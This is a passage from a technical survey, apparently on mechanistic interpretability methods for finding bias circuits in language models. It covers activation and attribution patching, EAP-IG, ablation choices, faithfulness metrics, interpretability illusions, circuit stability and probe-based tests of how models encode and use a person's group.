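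Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component that uses that output. To find out which of these components matter, the same study uses path patching, which limits the change to the route from one component to a later one. For a loan decision, this could show whether a head that picks up the applicant's name affects the output directly or through a later head.

### Why the shares need not add up

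The indirect effects of separate components can add up to more or less than the total effect. If one head accounts for 20% of the total, the effects of the others need not add up to 80%.

The effects of patching individual components can add up to more than the total effect when the components work in sequence. Suppose an early MLP layer encodes the stereotype that nurses are female, and a later head copies this information to the end of the sentence. Patching either one can produce the same change in the pronoun, so adding the two effects would count that change twice.

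The components' shares of the output difference can add up to less than 100% when components duplicate each other. If two heads both copy the stereotype and either one is enough to produce the stereotyped pronoun, patching one head changes almost nothing, while patching both changes the pronoun. Testing one head at a time could therefore miss both. Other components make the stereotyped pronoun less likely, so the positive shares alone may exceed 100%.

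The choice of scale also affects whether the heads' separate effects add up to their combined effect. In the invented example, each unit of logit difference multiplies the odds of "he" by about 2.7, a proportional increase of 1.7. If five heads each contribute one unit and don't interact, their separate proportional increases sum to 8.6, but together they multiply the odds by 148, a proportional increase of 147.

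This affects one of the best-known findings of Vig and colleagues. They patched neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, in GPT-2 small. The effects of single neurons summed to 4.0, while patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3, so they concluded that neurons "combine synergistically". Most of the apparent synergy disappears on a logarithmic scale. A small proportional effect nearly equals the change in the logarithm of the ratio, so the sum for single neurons stays at roughly 4.0, while the joint effect becomes the natural logarithm of 113.3 (the effect plus 1), which is about 4.7. This conversion is rough because the figures are averages over sentences with very different effects. In GPT-2 large, the same calculation gives 2.1 and 4.6, which leaves more room for real interaction. Vig and colleagues also report that their results were robust to the choice of measure.

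For attention heads, they found that the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect, and concluded that heads work mostly independently. But they measured the heads on a different dataset, where the total effect for GPT-2 small was only 0.25. Proportional and logarithmic changes are nearly the same at that size, so the choice of scale may explain much of the contrast between cooperating neurons and independent heads.

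### Estimating every patch at once

Patching components one at a time is slow. GPT-2 small is a very small model with 144 attention heads, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components. The paper's gender-bias dataset has 986 sentences, so patching every edge in every sentence would take about 32 million runs.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate based on slopes. Let a be a component's activation in the nurse run and a′ its activation in the engineer run, and treat the output y as a function of that activation. A Taylor expansion gives

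y(a′) = y(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇y(a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a) + …

where ∇y(a) is the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast y changes with each number in the activation, and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change. If we keep only the first-order term, we get

indirect effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇y(a),

or the activation difference times the gradient.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head's activation has two entries, (0.5, 1.0) in the nurse run and (1.5, 0.5) in the engineer run. The difference is (1.0, −0.5). If the gradient is (0.8, −0.4), the estimated effect is 1.0 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 1.0, the same as the patching result above.

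Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and named the method edge attribution patching, or EAP. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, replacing what component u sends to component v changes v's input by the difference in u's output. The estimate becomes

score of edge u→v = (u's output in the second run − u's output in the first) · (gradient of y with respect to v's input).

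For each prompt pair, EAP needs two forward passes to record the activations, one on each prompt, and one backward pass to compute all the gradients, however many edges the model has. Syed and colleagues then keep the edges whose scores have the largest absolute values.

#### How good the estimates are

Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and EAP tended to overestimate effects by a factor of about two. Yet on two of three tasks, EAP was better at recovering circuits that researchers had previously worked out by hand than ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which patches edges and removes those that make little difference. This is probably because choosing the most important edges requires only a roughly correct ranking. Because the sizes of the scores are unreliable, an EAP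 score of 1 should not be read as "1 of the 5 units" until it has been checked with a real patch.

The estimate fails when the output is flat at the starting point. Suppose y equals an activation up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the activation is 2 in the first run and 0 in the second, a real patch lowers y by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the component a score of zero. This can happen when the researcher measures probabilities and the stereotype is strong. If "she" already has a probability of 99.9%, small changes to any component barely affect that probability.

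Integrated gradients address this by averaging the slope between the two runs. In the example, the slope is 0 for half of the distance and 1 for the other half. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the difference of −2 gives −1, the correct answer. Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with EAP in a method called EAP-IG. It blends the two prompts' token embeddings (the vectors that represent the words) in several steps, computes the gradients at each step and uses their average in the EAP formula. Five steps were enough, so the method still needs far less computation than patching every edge. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) improves the averaging without extra computation by taking each gradient at the middle of a step instead of at its end.

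EAP-IG is still an approximation. The model was never trained on a blend of "nurse" and "engineer", and blending the whole input changes many components at once, while a patch changes only one. Hanna and colleagues found that the errors in EAP-IG's scores were not consistently smaller than those in EAP's. But EAP-IG's scores correlated more closely with those from real patching, and its ranking of the top 50 or so edges agreed with patching more often than EAP's did. On the gender-bias task, real patching still found more faithful circuits than either approximation at sizes of up to 500 edges, meaning that its circuits, run on their own, reproduced the full model's behaviour more closely.

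Another option is to estimate the second-order term that EAP leaves out. Zhang and Wang (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026) found that most of EAP's error comes from the way later layers respond to a patch, not from the patched component. Earlier corrections used only the curvature at the component, which was 2 to 66 times smaller than the curvature of the whole network and almost uncorrelated with it. Zhang and Wang instead add ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a), which takes one more backward pass for each component. To save time, they first compute the ratio of this term to the first-order estimate and correct only the components where the ratio is large. A version that divides the patch into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

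The tests included pairs in which only a name changed, so the results are relevant to loan audits. But the correction still treats components one at a time. When a researcher patches two components at the same time, the expansion contains a further term that depends on both changes, and computing it for every possible pair would take a lot of computation. A ranking of single components can therefore miss two heads that duplicate each other.

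### Four things called a circuit

These methods can produce quite different results, and researchers often use the word "circuit" for all of them. The examples in the table are hypothetical findings about a model that screens loan applications.

| Result | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A list of heads or neurons | Twelve heads change the decision when the name changes | How the heads work together |
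| A graph of edges | An early MLP layer sends something about the name to a middle head, which passes it to the end of the prompt | What information each edge carries |
| A graph of SAE features | A feature for Black-associated names strengthens a feature for credit risk | Whether the labels are right, and what the features fail to capture |
| A single direction | Shifting the activations along one direction changes the approval rate | Which parts of the model produce and use the direction |

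**Lists** of model parts are the easiest to produce and to use, since a researcher can switch off or retrain whatever is on the list. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses a form of integrated gradients to find "social bias neurons" and then suppresses them. But two lists may measure different things. Veloso and Schütze also rank neurons with integrated gradients, but they raise each neuron from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and measure the effect on the probability of the expected answer, rather than comparing two prompts. A neuron that helps the model produce any pronoun could score highly on this test, although it would have no effect in a patching experiment that only changes "nurse" to "engineer".

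**Graphs of edges** include the connections between parts of the model as well as the parts themselves, called nodes. In *MIB*, the nodes are typically heads and MLP layers. The edges matter because the same heads can take part in many tasks. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for any two of their tasks shared at least a quarter of their combined nodes, even for tasks as different as comparing years and making verbs agree with their subjects. The overlap in edges was often only 5 to 15%. A one-quarter overlap between the heads for gender bias and those for race bias would therefore be little evidence of a common mechanism.

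**Graphs of SAE features** use components that are meant to have clearer meanings. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey that researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept. Researchers can then score features the same way they score heads, and Zhang and Wang note that recent large-scale circuit tracing does this.

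SAE features may not be worth the extra step. *MIB* found them no better than ordinary neurons for locating the variables a model uses in tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that small circuits can be found among the neurons. Neither result is about bias. A feature that seems to stand for "Black-associated name" would be very useful to an auditor, but the label is a researcher's interpretation and needs its own test on new names.

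**A single direction** is a weighted combination of neurons, usually at one layer. Karvonen and Marks, for example, neutralised race directions in their hiring experiments. Adding or removing a direction can show that the information it carries affects the decision. But a direction has no nodes or edges, so it cannot show how that information reaches the decision. Researchers can combine directions with circuit tracing. *What Drives Representation Steering?*, for example, traces the circuit through which a direction makes a model refuse requests.

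### The first maps of gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues tested neurons and attention heads in separate experiments, mainly on versions of GPT-2 with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters. For neurons, they used 2,873 sentences, replacing female-stereotyped occupations such as "nurse" with "man" and male-stereotyped occupations with "woman". For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (if "she" is the nurse) or "was screaming" (if "she" is the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and patched the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word.

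The bias came from training. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights had a total effect of 0.12 on the occupation sentences, compared with 112.3 for the trained model. The effect seemed concentrated in a small part of the network. Patching 10 of its 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads selected were all in layers 4 and 5, near the middle. One of these six attended to the stereotypical person in the sentence, another to the words just after that person, and a third to the other person.

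Many of the other 134 heads also mattered, because they reduced the effect. A selection of the strongest positive heads can match the full model by leaving these out. For the main results, Vig and colleagues removed sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest, which left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 small and roughly doubled the average effect. The most important heads were largely the same across versions of the data, so the filtering probably affects the measured size of the bias more than its location.

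The top 4% of neurons were enough to match the full effect, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer. The researchers patched neurons at the position of the occupation word, where replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word in the prompt. The early neurons carry the new word into the model, so their large effect doesn't show that the model associates nurses with women there.

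#### Three search methods and an attempt to remove the bias

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues compared three ways of finding the attention heads responsible for gender bias in GPT-2 small. The first was the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues, which patches one head at a time. The second was ACDC, and the third was their own method, DiffMask+, which learns how much of each head's output to replace, as a number between 0 and 1. The training rewards a large change in the pronoun and penalises replacing many heads or changing the model's other predictions.

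Five heads ranked in the top ten under all three methods. Three random selections of ten heads would share only about 0.05 heads on average, so the agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance. But all three methods replaced activations using the same pairs of sentences, so their results don't confirm each other independently.

Chintam and colleagues found the heads mostly in the last few layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found them in the middle. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the datasets explain the difference, since predicting a pronoun after "The nurse said that" is a different task from working out whom a pronoun refers to. The interventions also differed, as Chintam and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs at the last word and Vig and colleagues replaced the attention weights. Either way, a description of the heads responsible for gender bias in GPT-2 small is incomplete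 unless it names the task and the intervention.

Chintam and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected heads on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. If the search had found the right heads, tuning them should have reduced the bias with little damage to the model's other abilities. When they tuned the DiffMask+ heads, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the more stereotypical sentence fell from 0.58 to 0.55 on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of paired sentences. Tuning ten random heads brought no improvement, which is good evidence that the choice of heads mattered.

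The other results are less encouraging. On WinoBias, which tests whom a pronoun refers to, tuning the selected heads improved the score by only 0.9 to 1.4%, while tuning the last four attention layers or the whole model improved it by more than 4%. Even on the occupation sentences used to find the heads, tuning the last four layers worked slightly better than tuning any of the selected sets. Tuning the selected heads did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text than tuning the whole model. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by about 17% instead of 44%. But tuning ten random heads also raised it by 17%, so the smaller increase came from changing fewer parameters, not from which heads were chosen.

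### Larger models and newer methods

Prakash and Lee (2024), in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, applied patching to three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They replaced activations at the occupation word with those for an occupation of the opposite stereotype, such as "nanny" for "wrestler". Patching only MLP layers 1 to 5 reversed the preferred pronoun in 75% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 73% for Mistral 7B. The text the patched models then generated usually still mentioned the original occupation, so the patch had changed the gender association without replacing the word's whole meaning.

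The effect was much less concentrated in a few attention heads than it was in GPT-2. Prakash and Lee used attribution patching to select up to 100 heads that might copy the gender information to later words, but patching these heads did not reverse the pronoun. In Llama 3 8B, they had to patch all the heads in about 15 layers on average to reverse it in 80% of cases. Reversing the pronoun is a stricter test than changing its probability, so a few heads may still have had a measurable effect. Vig and colleagues found ten heads that accounted for the bias in GPT-2 small, but that is not a reason for an auditor to expect the same in a larger model.

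Researchers still use activation patching, mainly to check components that a faster method has already selected. To select those components, they now mostly use EAP and EAP-IG instead of ACDC or patching every component. *MIB* compared the available methods in 2025 and found that attribution methods, such as EAP, and mask-learning methods, such as DiffMask+, performed best.

Several newer methods build on these. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests RelP, which replaces the ordinary gradient with one computed under modified rules for passing the signal backwards through the network. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns the importance scores through training and applies them to neurons, SAE features and whole components. It finds that its rankings differ from those of older methods mainly in how highly they rank the MLP layers. This complicates research on bias,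 because Prakash and Lee located the gender association in the early MLP layers.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search without prompt pairs. The researchers collected 100 sentences for a task, wrote five paraphrases of each, and computed how the task's output measure would change with each of the model's weights. They averaged these gradients over the paraphrases to reduce the influence of wording, then looked for patterns common to the sentences and ranked the model's components by how strongly each contributed to those patterns. On a gender-bias task in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads had more effect than those selected by any of three versions of EAP. The researchers still needed prompt pairs to measure that effect, and they tested the method only on two models with fewer than 200 million parameters.

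The method suits pronouns because the output measure, which compares "he" with "she", already specifies gender. If a researcher instead applied it to loan applications and measured the logit difference between "approve" and "deny", it would find the parts of the model that matter for approving loans in general. Most of these presumably deal with income, debts and credit history. To find the parts that make the decision depend on the applicant's race, the researcher would still have to compare applications that differ in a signal of race.

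## When a circuit counts as an explanation

A circuit search always returns a circuit, even if the parts it selects do not work together as a mechanism. A team investigating why a model treats groups of loan applicants differently therefore needs separate tests of whether the circuit explains the difference.

### Five standards

- Faithfulness: the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the researcher disables or corrupts the rest of the model.
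- Completeness: the circuit includes every part that contributes to the behaviour, so removing the circuit removes the behaviour.
- Minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary parts.
- Specificity: removing the circuit has little effect on the model's other behaviour.
- Uniqueness: no other circuit meets these standards equally well.

Papers don't use these words consistently. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) calls the isolated test "sufficiency" and associates "faithfulness" with tests that disable the circuit inside the full model.

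In an invented example, a model's logit for "approve" exceeds its logit for "deny" by 2.0 when the applicant has a white-associated name and by 1.0 when the applicant has a Black-associated name. Heads A and B both copy the applicant's apparent race to the end of the prompt, and either alone is enough to produce the whole 1.0 gap between the names. Head B also copies the applicant's income. Head C only tracks punctuation.

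To test a circuit alone, a researcher runs the model on the application with the white-associated name and replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from the other run. To test the model without the circuit, the researcher replaces only the circuit's activations.

| Circuit | Gap it reproduces alone | Gap that remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 0 |
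| A, B and C | 1.0 | 0 |

Head A alone is faithful and minimal but not complete, because B still produces the gap without A. It is not unique either, since B alone is just as faithful. Heads A and B together are complete, and adding C makes the circuit larger than necessary. But A and B together are not specific, because switching off both would remove the bias and also stop the income from reaching the decision.

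*MIB* turns faithfulness into a number:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(empty circuit)),

where m is the logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. Head A scores (2.0 − 1.0) ÷ (2.0 − 1.0) = 1. In a bias study, the denominator is the output gap itself. If two groups of names get nearly the same average score, the researcher is dividing by a number close to zero, so this measure can't assess a circuit for a bias that the outputs don't show.

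A faithfulness score above 1 is no better than a score of 1, because it can mean that the circuit leaves out heads that counteract the bias, like those Vig and colleagues found in GPT-2. One of the two summary scores in *MIB* penalises this by averaging the distance between faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, so 0 is the best score. The benchmark includes indirect object identification, in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". On this task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scored 0.03 and randomly chosen edges scored 0.75. On hard school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, EAP-IG scored 0.22 and randomly chosen edges scored 0.74.

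Large circuits dominate this average. A method would still score about 0.03 if its circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything with 5%. A bias study should therefore report faithfulness at the size of its own circuit.

Specificity needs a separate test because the search for a circuit uses only one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on GPT-2 Medium in which the circuit for indirect objects shared about 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects. Switching off the shared heads to change one behaviour could well damage the other.

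### Scores that depend on the ablation method

Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations outside it with other values, which is called ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six choices this involves, such as what to insert, at which token positions, and whether to replace whole components or single edges. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

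Miller and colleagues then retested the best-known circuit for identifying indirect objects, which Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand in GPT-2 small. Wang's team replaced whole components with average activations and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller's team replaced single edges instead, the median recovery rose well above 100%. Some other combinations of methodological choices gave scores below 0%.

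Even the order of averaging made a substantial difference. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 80%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. This matters for bias research because many prompt pairs produce almost no gap and can distort an average of percentages. Dividing the averages is safer, provided the average gap is clearly different from zero.

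Which edges belong to the circuit can also depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both, but replacing it with zeros breaks the model. Earlier tests had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, and three search methods that used or approximated replacement from another prompt had seemed to fail. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit.

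In a loan model, zeroing activations would similarly pick out parts that recognise a mortgage application or choose between "A" and "B". Replacing activations with those from the same application under another name removes only what differs between the names, so it is the better main test for bias. If the score drops sharply under a second method, such as replacing activations with their averages, the researcher should find out what else that method removed.

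The ablation should also match the kind of circuit the search returned. Many studies find a set of edges but keep every outgoing connection of the components involved when they test it, so they test a much larger circuit than the one they found. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping these extra connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Edges that score well but don't work together

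EAP can misjudge the effect of a single edge. It also ranks each edge separately, so a circuit built from its scores may keep an edge from a middle head to the output but drop the edges that bring information to that head. In Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy on a copying task, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%.

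This seems to conflict with *MIB*, where EAP-IG performed best on average. But that comparison did not include ACDC, and it measured the logit difference between two given answers. An accurate answer on the copying task requires ranking the right token above every other token in the vocabulary, which is harder for an incomplete circuit. A bias study that uses EAP-IG should check that the circuit's edges form connected paths and then test the whole circuit with real ablations.

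Replacing estimates with exact patching does not solve the problem, because exact patching also tests one edge at a time. In *MIB*, exact patching scored 0.49 for indirect objects in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, far worse than EAP-IG's 0.02, though the researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, two versions of EAP-IG ranked an edge from that circuit above an edge outside it 71% and 81% of the time, compared with 28% for exact patching and 44% for random scores.

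A later competition based on the benchmark produced some improvements. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Unnatural activations and backup components

If an ablation puts the model in a state that no text would produce, the output may only show how the model malfunctions. Replacing a head's output with zeros is a common cause, since its usual output can be far from zero. Replacing it with an average stays closer to normal but can also create an unnatural state. If a model represents men at +3 and women at −3 along some direction, the average is 0, a value that may not occur for any applicant.

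The main argument for using an activation from another prompt is that the model really produces it. But the combination may still be new to the model, as when one head behaves as if the prompt said "engineer" while the rest of the model is processing "nurse". A simple check is to compare the altered state with the original. A large change is a clear warning, although even a small change can be unusual. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the residual stream and found that its cosine similarity to the original stayed close to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, and that its length hardly changed.

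Other parts of the model can also compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that later heads increased their contributions when an important head was disabled, and named this the Hydra effect. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the gap between two names, and a normally inactive backup head adds 0.8 when the first is disabled. Patching the first head then shows an effect of only 0.2, so a search may discard that head.

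To detect this, a researcher can hold the later heads at their original activations during the patch. That restores the measured effect to 1.0, but it also blocks any real influence that passes through those heads. Removing several heads together is a useful second check. The 1.0 is the relevant number for explaining how the model normally produces the gap, but a developer who deletes the head to reduce the bias should expect an improvement of only 0.2.

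### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, such as a supposed race direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output as intended even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

They illustrate the problem with a network that simply returns its input. It has three hidden units:

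- Unit 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output.
- Unit 2 is always 0, but the output would include twice its value if it changed.
- Unit 3 copies the input and passes it to the output.

With an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. With an input of 3, the hidden units are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along a direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The runs differ by 2 in unit 1 and do not differ in unit 2, and the patch spreads this difference over both units, adding 1 to each. The hidden units become (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as in the second run. The direction therefore appears to carry the input to the output, but normally only unit 3 does.

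Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. They applied DAS to an MLP layer that seemed to contribute little to identifying indirect objects. Patching the trained direction reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

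A direction trained in the residual stream lost much less of its effect under the same correction, reducing the difference by 140.7% before it and 127.5% after. MLP layers are especially prone to this loss because they compress their hidden activations. The layer tested here turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the independent directions have no effect on its output.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical cases of the illusion to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

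The small network supports part of this objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer would make the "illusory" direction the faithful one, so the label depends on the choice of axes. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

The dispute matters for only some claims in bias research. To claim that a direction can be used to change loan decisions, a study only has to show that changing the direction changes the decisions. The study also has to rule out a dormant pathway if it claims that the model relies on this direction when reading an applicant's name.

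Patching the whole activation gives a baseline for both claims. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first-order approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole activation moves the output by 2 and a learned direction moves it by 6, the rest must move it by about −4. The direction's larger effect therefore doesn't mean that it isolates the concept better.

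On film reviews in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a DAS direction had three times the effect of changing the entire input. Most of these excessive effects disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the model's own effect instead of rewarding larger ones. A study that learns a race direction should also report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. The same comparison would help readers judge the strength of steering in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study.

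### Several circuits that fit equally well

More than one circuit can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and they could interpret each one, on average, as 535.8 different arrangements of logic gates.

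Across further networks, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. It fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. Language models learn many tasks, so this gives some reason to expect fewer such explanations in them, but the networks tested are far too small to settle the question.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide evidence from real language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the prompt, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different edges, and the circuits for rare words were consistently larger. Yet edges found with only one group of words also helped with the others. In every model but the smallest, the edges common to most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

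The researchers call the apparent difference "phantom specialization". To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to use two separate mechanisms, and the method distinguished the two mechanisms.

A bias study could easily mistake different circuits for different mechanisms. Names associated with minority groups are often rarer in the training data, so a search might return a larger circuit for them even if the model processes all names in the same way. Before claiming separate mechanisms, the researcher should test each group's circuit on the other group's names.

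How much uniqueness matters depends on how the circuit will be used. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. An auditor may need only one working pathway to show that names can influence a decision, but a developer who wants to remove the bias has to know whether another pathway would still produce it once the first is gone.

### How much circuits vary between samples

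Circuits also change when researchers repeat the search on slightly different data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset, picking prompts at random with replacement until each sample was as large as the original. They ran the search on every sample for GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72. With paraphrased prompts, the average was 0.799.

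Part of this variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean, which hardly matters for a strong edge but can affect whether a weak one is included in the circuit. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

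The search settings can matter even more. On a task in which Llama 3.2 1B Instruct completes a year, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges that had only three edges in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The two circuits were about equally good, giving a different answer from the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts.

Many of the other circuits were poor, however. Those from the bootstrap samples disagreed with the full model 44% of the time on average, so some of the instability may come from failed searches. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

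A lending study should resample names as well as applications, since applications that share a name are not independent. Researchers should also report a confidence interval for faithfulness, because a circuit's edges can change while its performance stays the same.

### Averages that hide prompt-specific circuits

Most circuit searches average each edge's score over all the prompts, which assumes that the model processes them all the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when this is false. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on the addition problems and 0.70 on the box questions.

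But the two tasks rely on different mechanisms. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes task, and one found on the boxes task alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had just combined edges from both, and its high faithfulness did not reveal this.

The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested each variant's circuit on the others. Both circuits worked on both variants in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one circuit transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In Qwen 2.5 7B, on a task with questions about boxes, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first object scored 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth.

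These results are compatible with the findings on common and rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only word frequency, while Rai and colleagues changed the structure or content of the prompts. In both studies, testing circuits on each other's prompts was more informative than comparing their edges. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred, not far below the 0.54 for pairs in which both did.

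Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for every prompt. On an indirect-object task, the circuits in GPT-2 small clustered by which name came first, while those in Pythia 160M depended more on small changes in wording. On a gender-pronoun task, the circuits averaged 28 edges in GPT-2 small and 7 in Gemma 2 2B. They are small partly because the method traces only what determines which tokens the attention heads attend to.

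In a bias study, averaging can also cancel opposite effects, for instance if a model penalises women's names in applications for engineering jobs but favours them for nursing jobs. Rai and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups with similar edge scores before searching for a circuit in each group. The researcher then has to test each circuit on the other groups' prompts, because sorting will produce groups even when the model uses the same mechanism for all the prompts.

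### Controls for a bias study

A basic control is to compare the circuit with random edges, as *MIB* does. The same idea applies to claims that gender and race share a direction or a larger subspace. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues compare the overlap between two tasks' subspaces with the overlap between random subspaces of the same size, and count the tasks' overlap as significant only if it exceeds 95% of the random results.

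| Control | What to report | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges of equal number | Faithfulness of many random circuits, and the effect of removing them | Any circuit of this size would do as well |
| Placebo pairs | The same search and tests with two names from one group | The circuit responds to any change of name |
| Held-out templates | Faithfulness on layouts and wordings not used in the search, with new names | The circuit works only for one form of prompt |
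| Confidence intervals over resampled prompts | Intervals for faithfulness and the average Jaccard index, with names resampled too | The circuit depends on a few prompts or names |
| A second ablation method | Faithfulness with another replacement, such as average activations | The score reflects the test more than the circuit |
| Unrelated tasks | Changes in other abilities after removing the circuit | The circuit is not specific to the bias |

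## Knowing a person's group and acting on it

A circuit that carries information about a person's group can pass every test of faithfulness and stability without being unfair, because some tasks require that information. A model that translates "The doctor finished her shift" into Spanish has to carry the doctor's gender to the noun to produce "la doctora". A model that screens loan applications might carry an applicant's gender from the name to the decision in much the same way, but this can be discriminatory because the decision does not require the applicant's gender.

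To show from a model's internals that it treats groups unfairly, a researcher has to establish three claims:

- Encoding: a classifier can read the person's group from the activations.
- Use: changing this information changes the output.
- Unfair use: nothing about the task justifies that change.

Researchers can test the first two claims on the model alone. The third also requires an outside standard, such as a lending law or the actual rate of a disease in each group. Shan and Mueller include such a standard in their definition of debiasing. A feature's indirect effect should be zero in tasks where the group is irrelevant, such as guessing an engineer's race, and should remain in tasks where it is relevant, such as recognising which gender a name suggests. Under this definition, people must still decide in which tasks the group is relevant.

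### What a probe can establish

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as gender, from activations. Most probes use logistic regression:

probability that the name is a woman's = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · a + b)),

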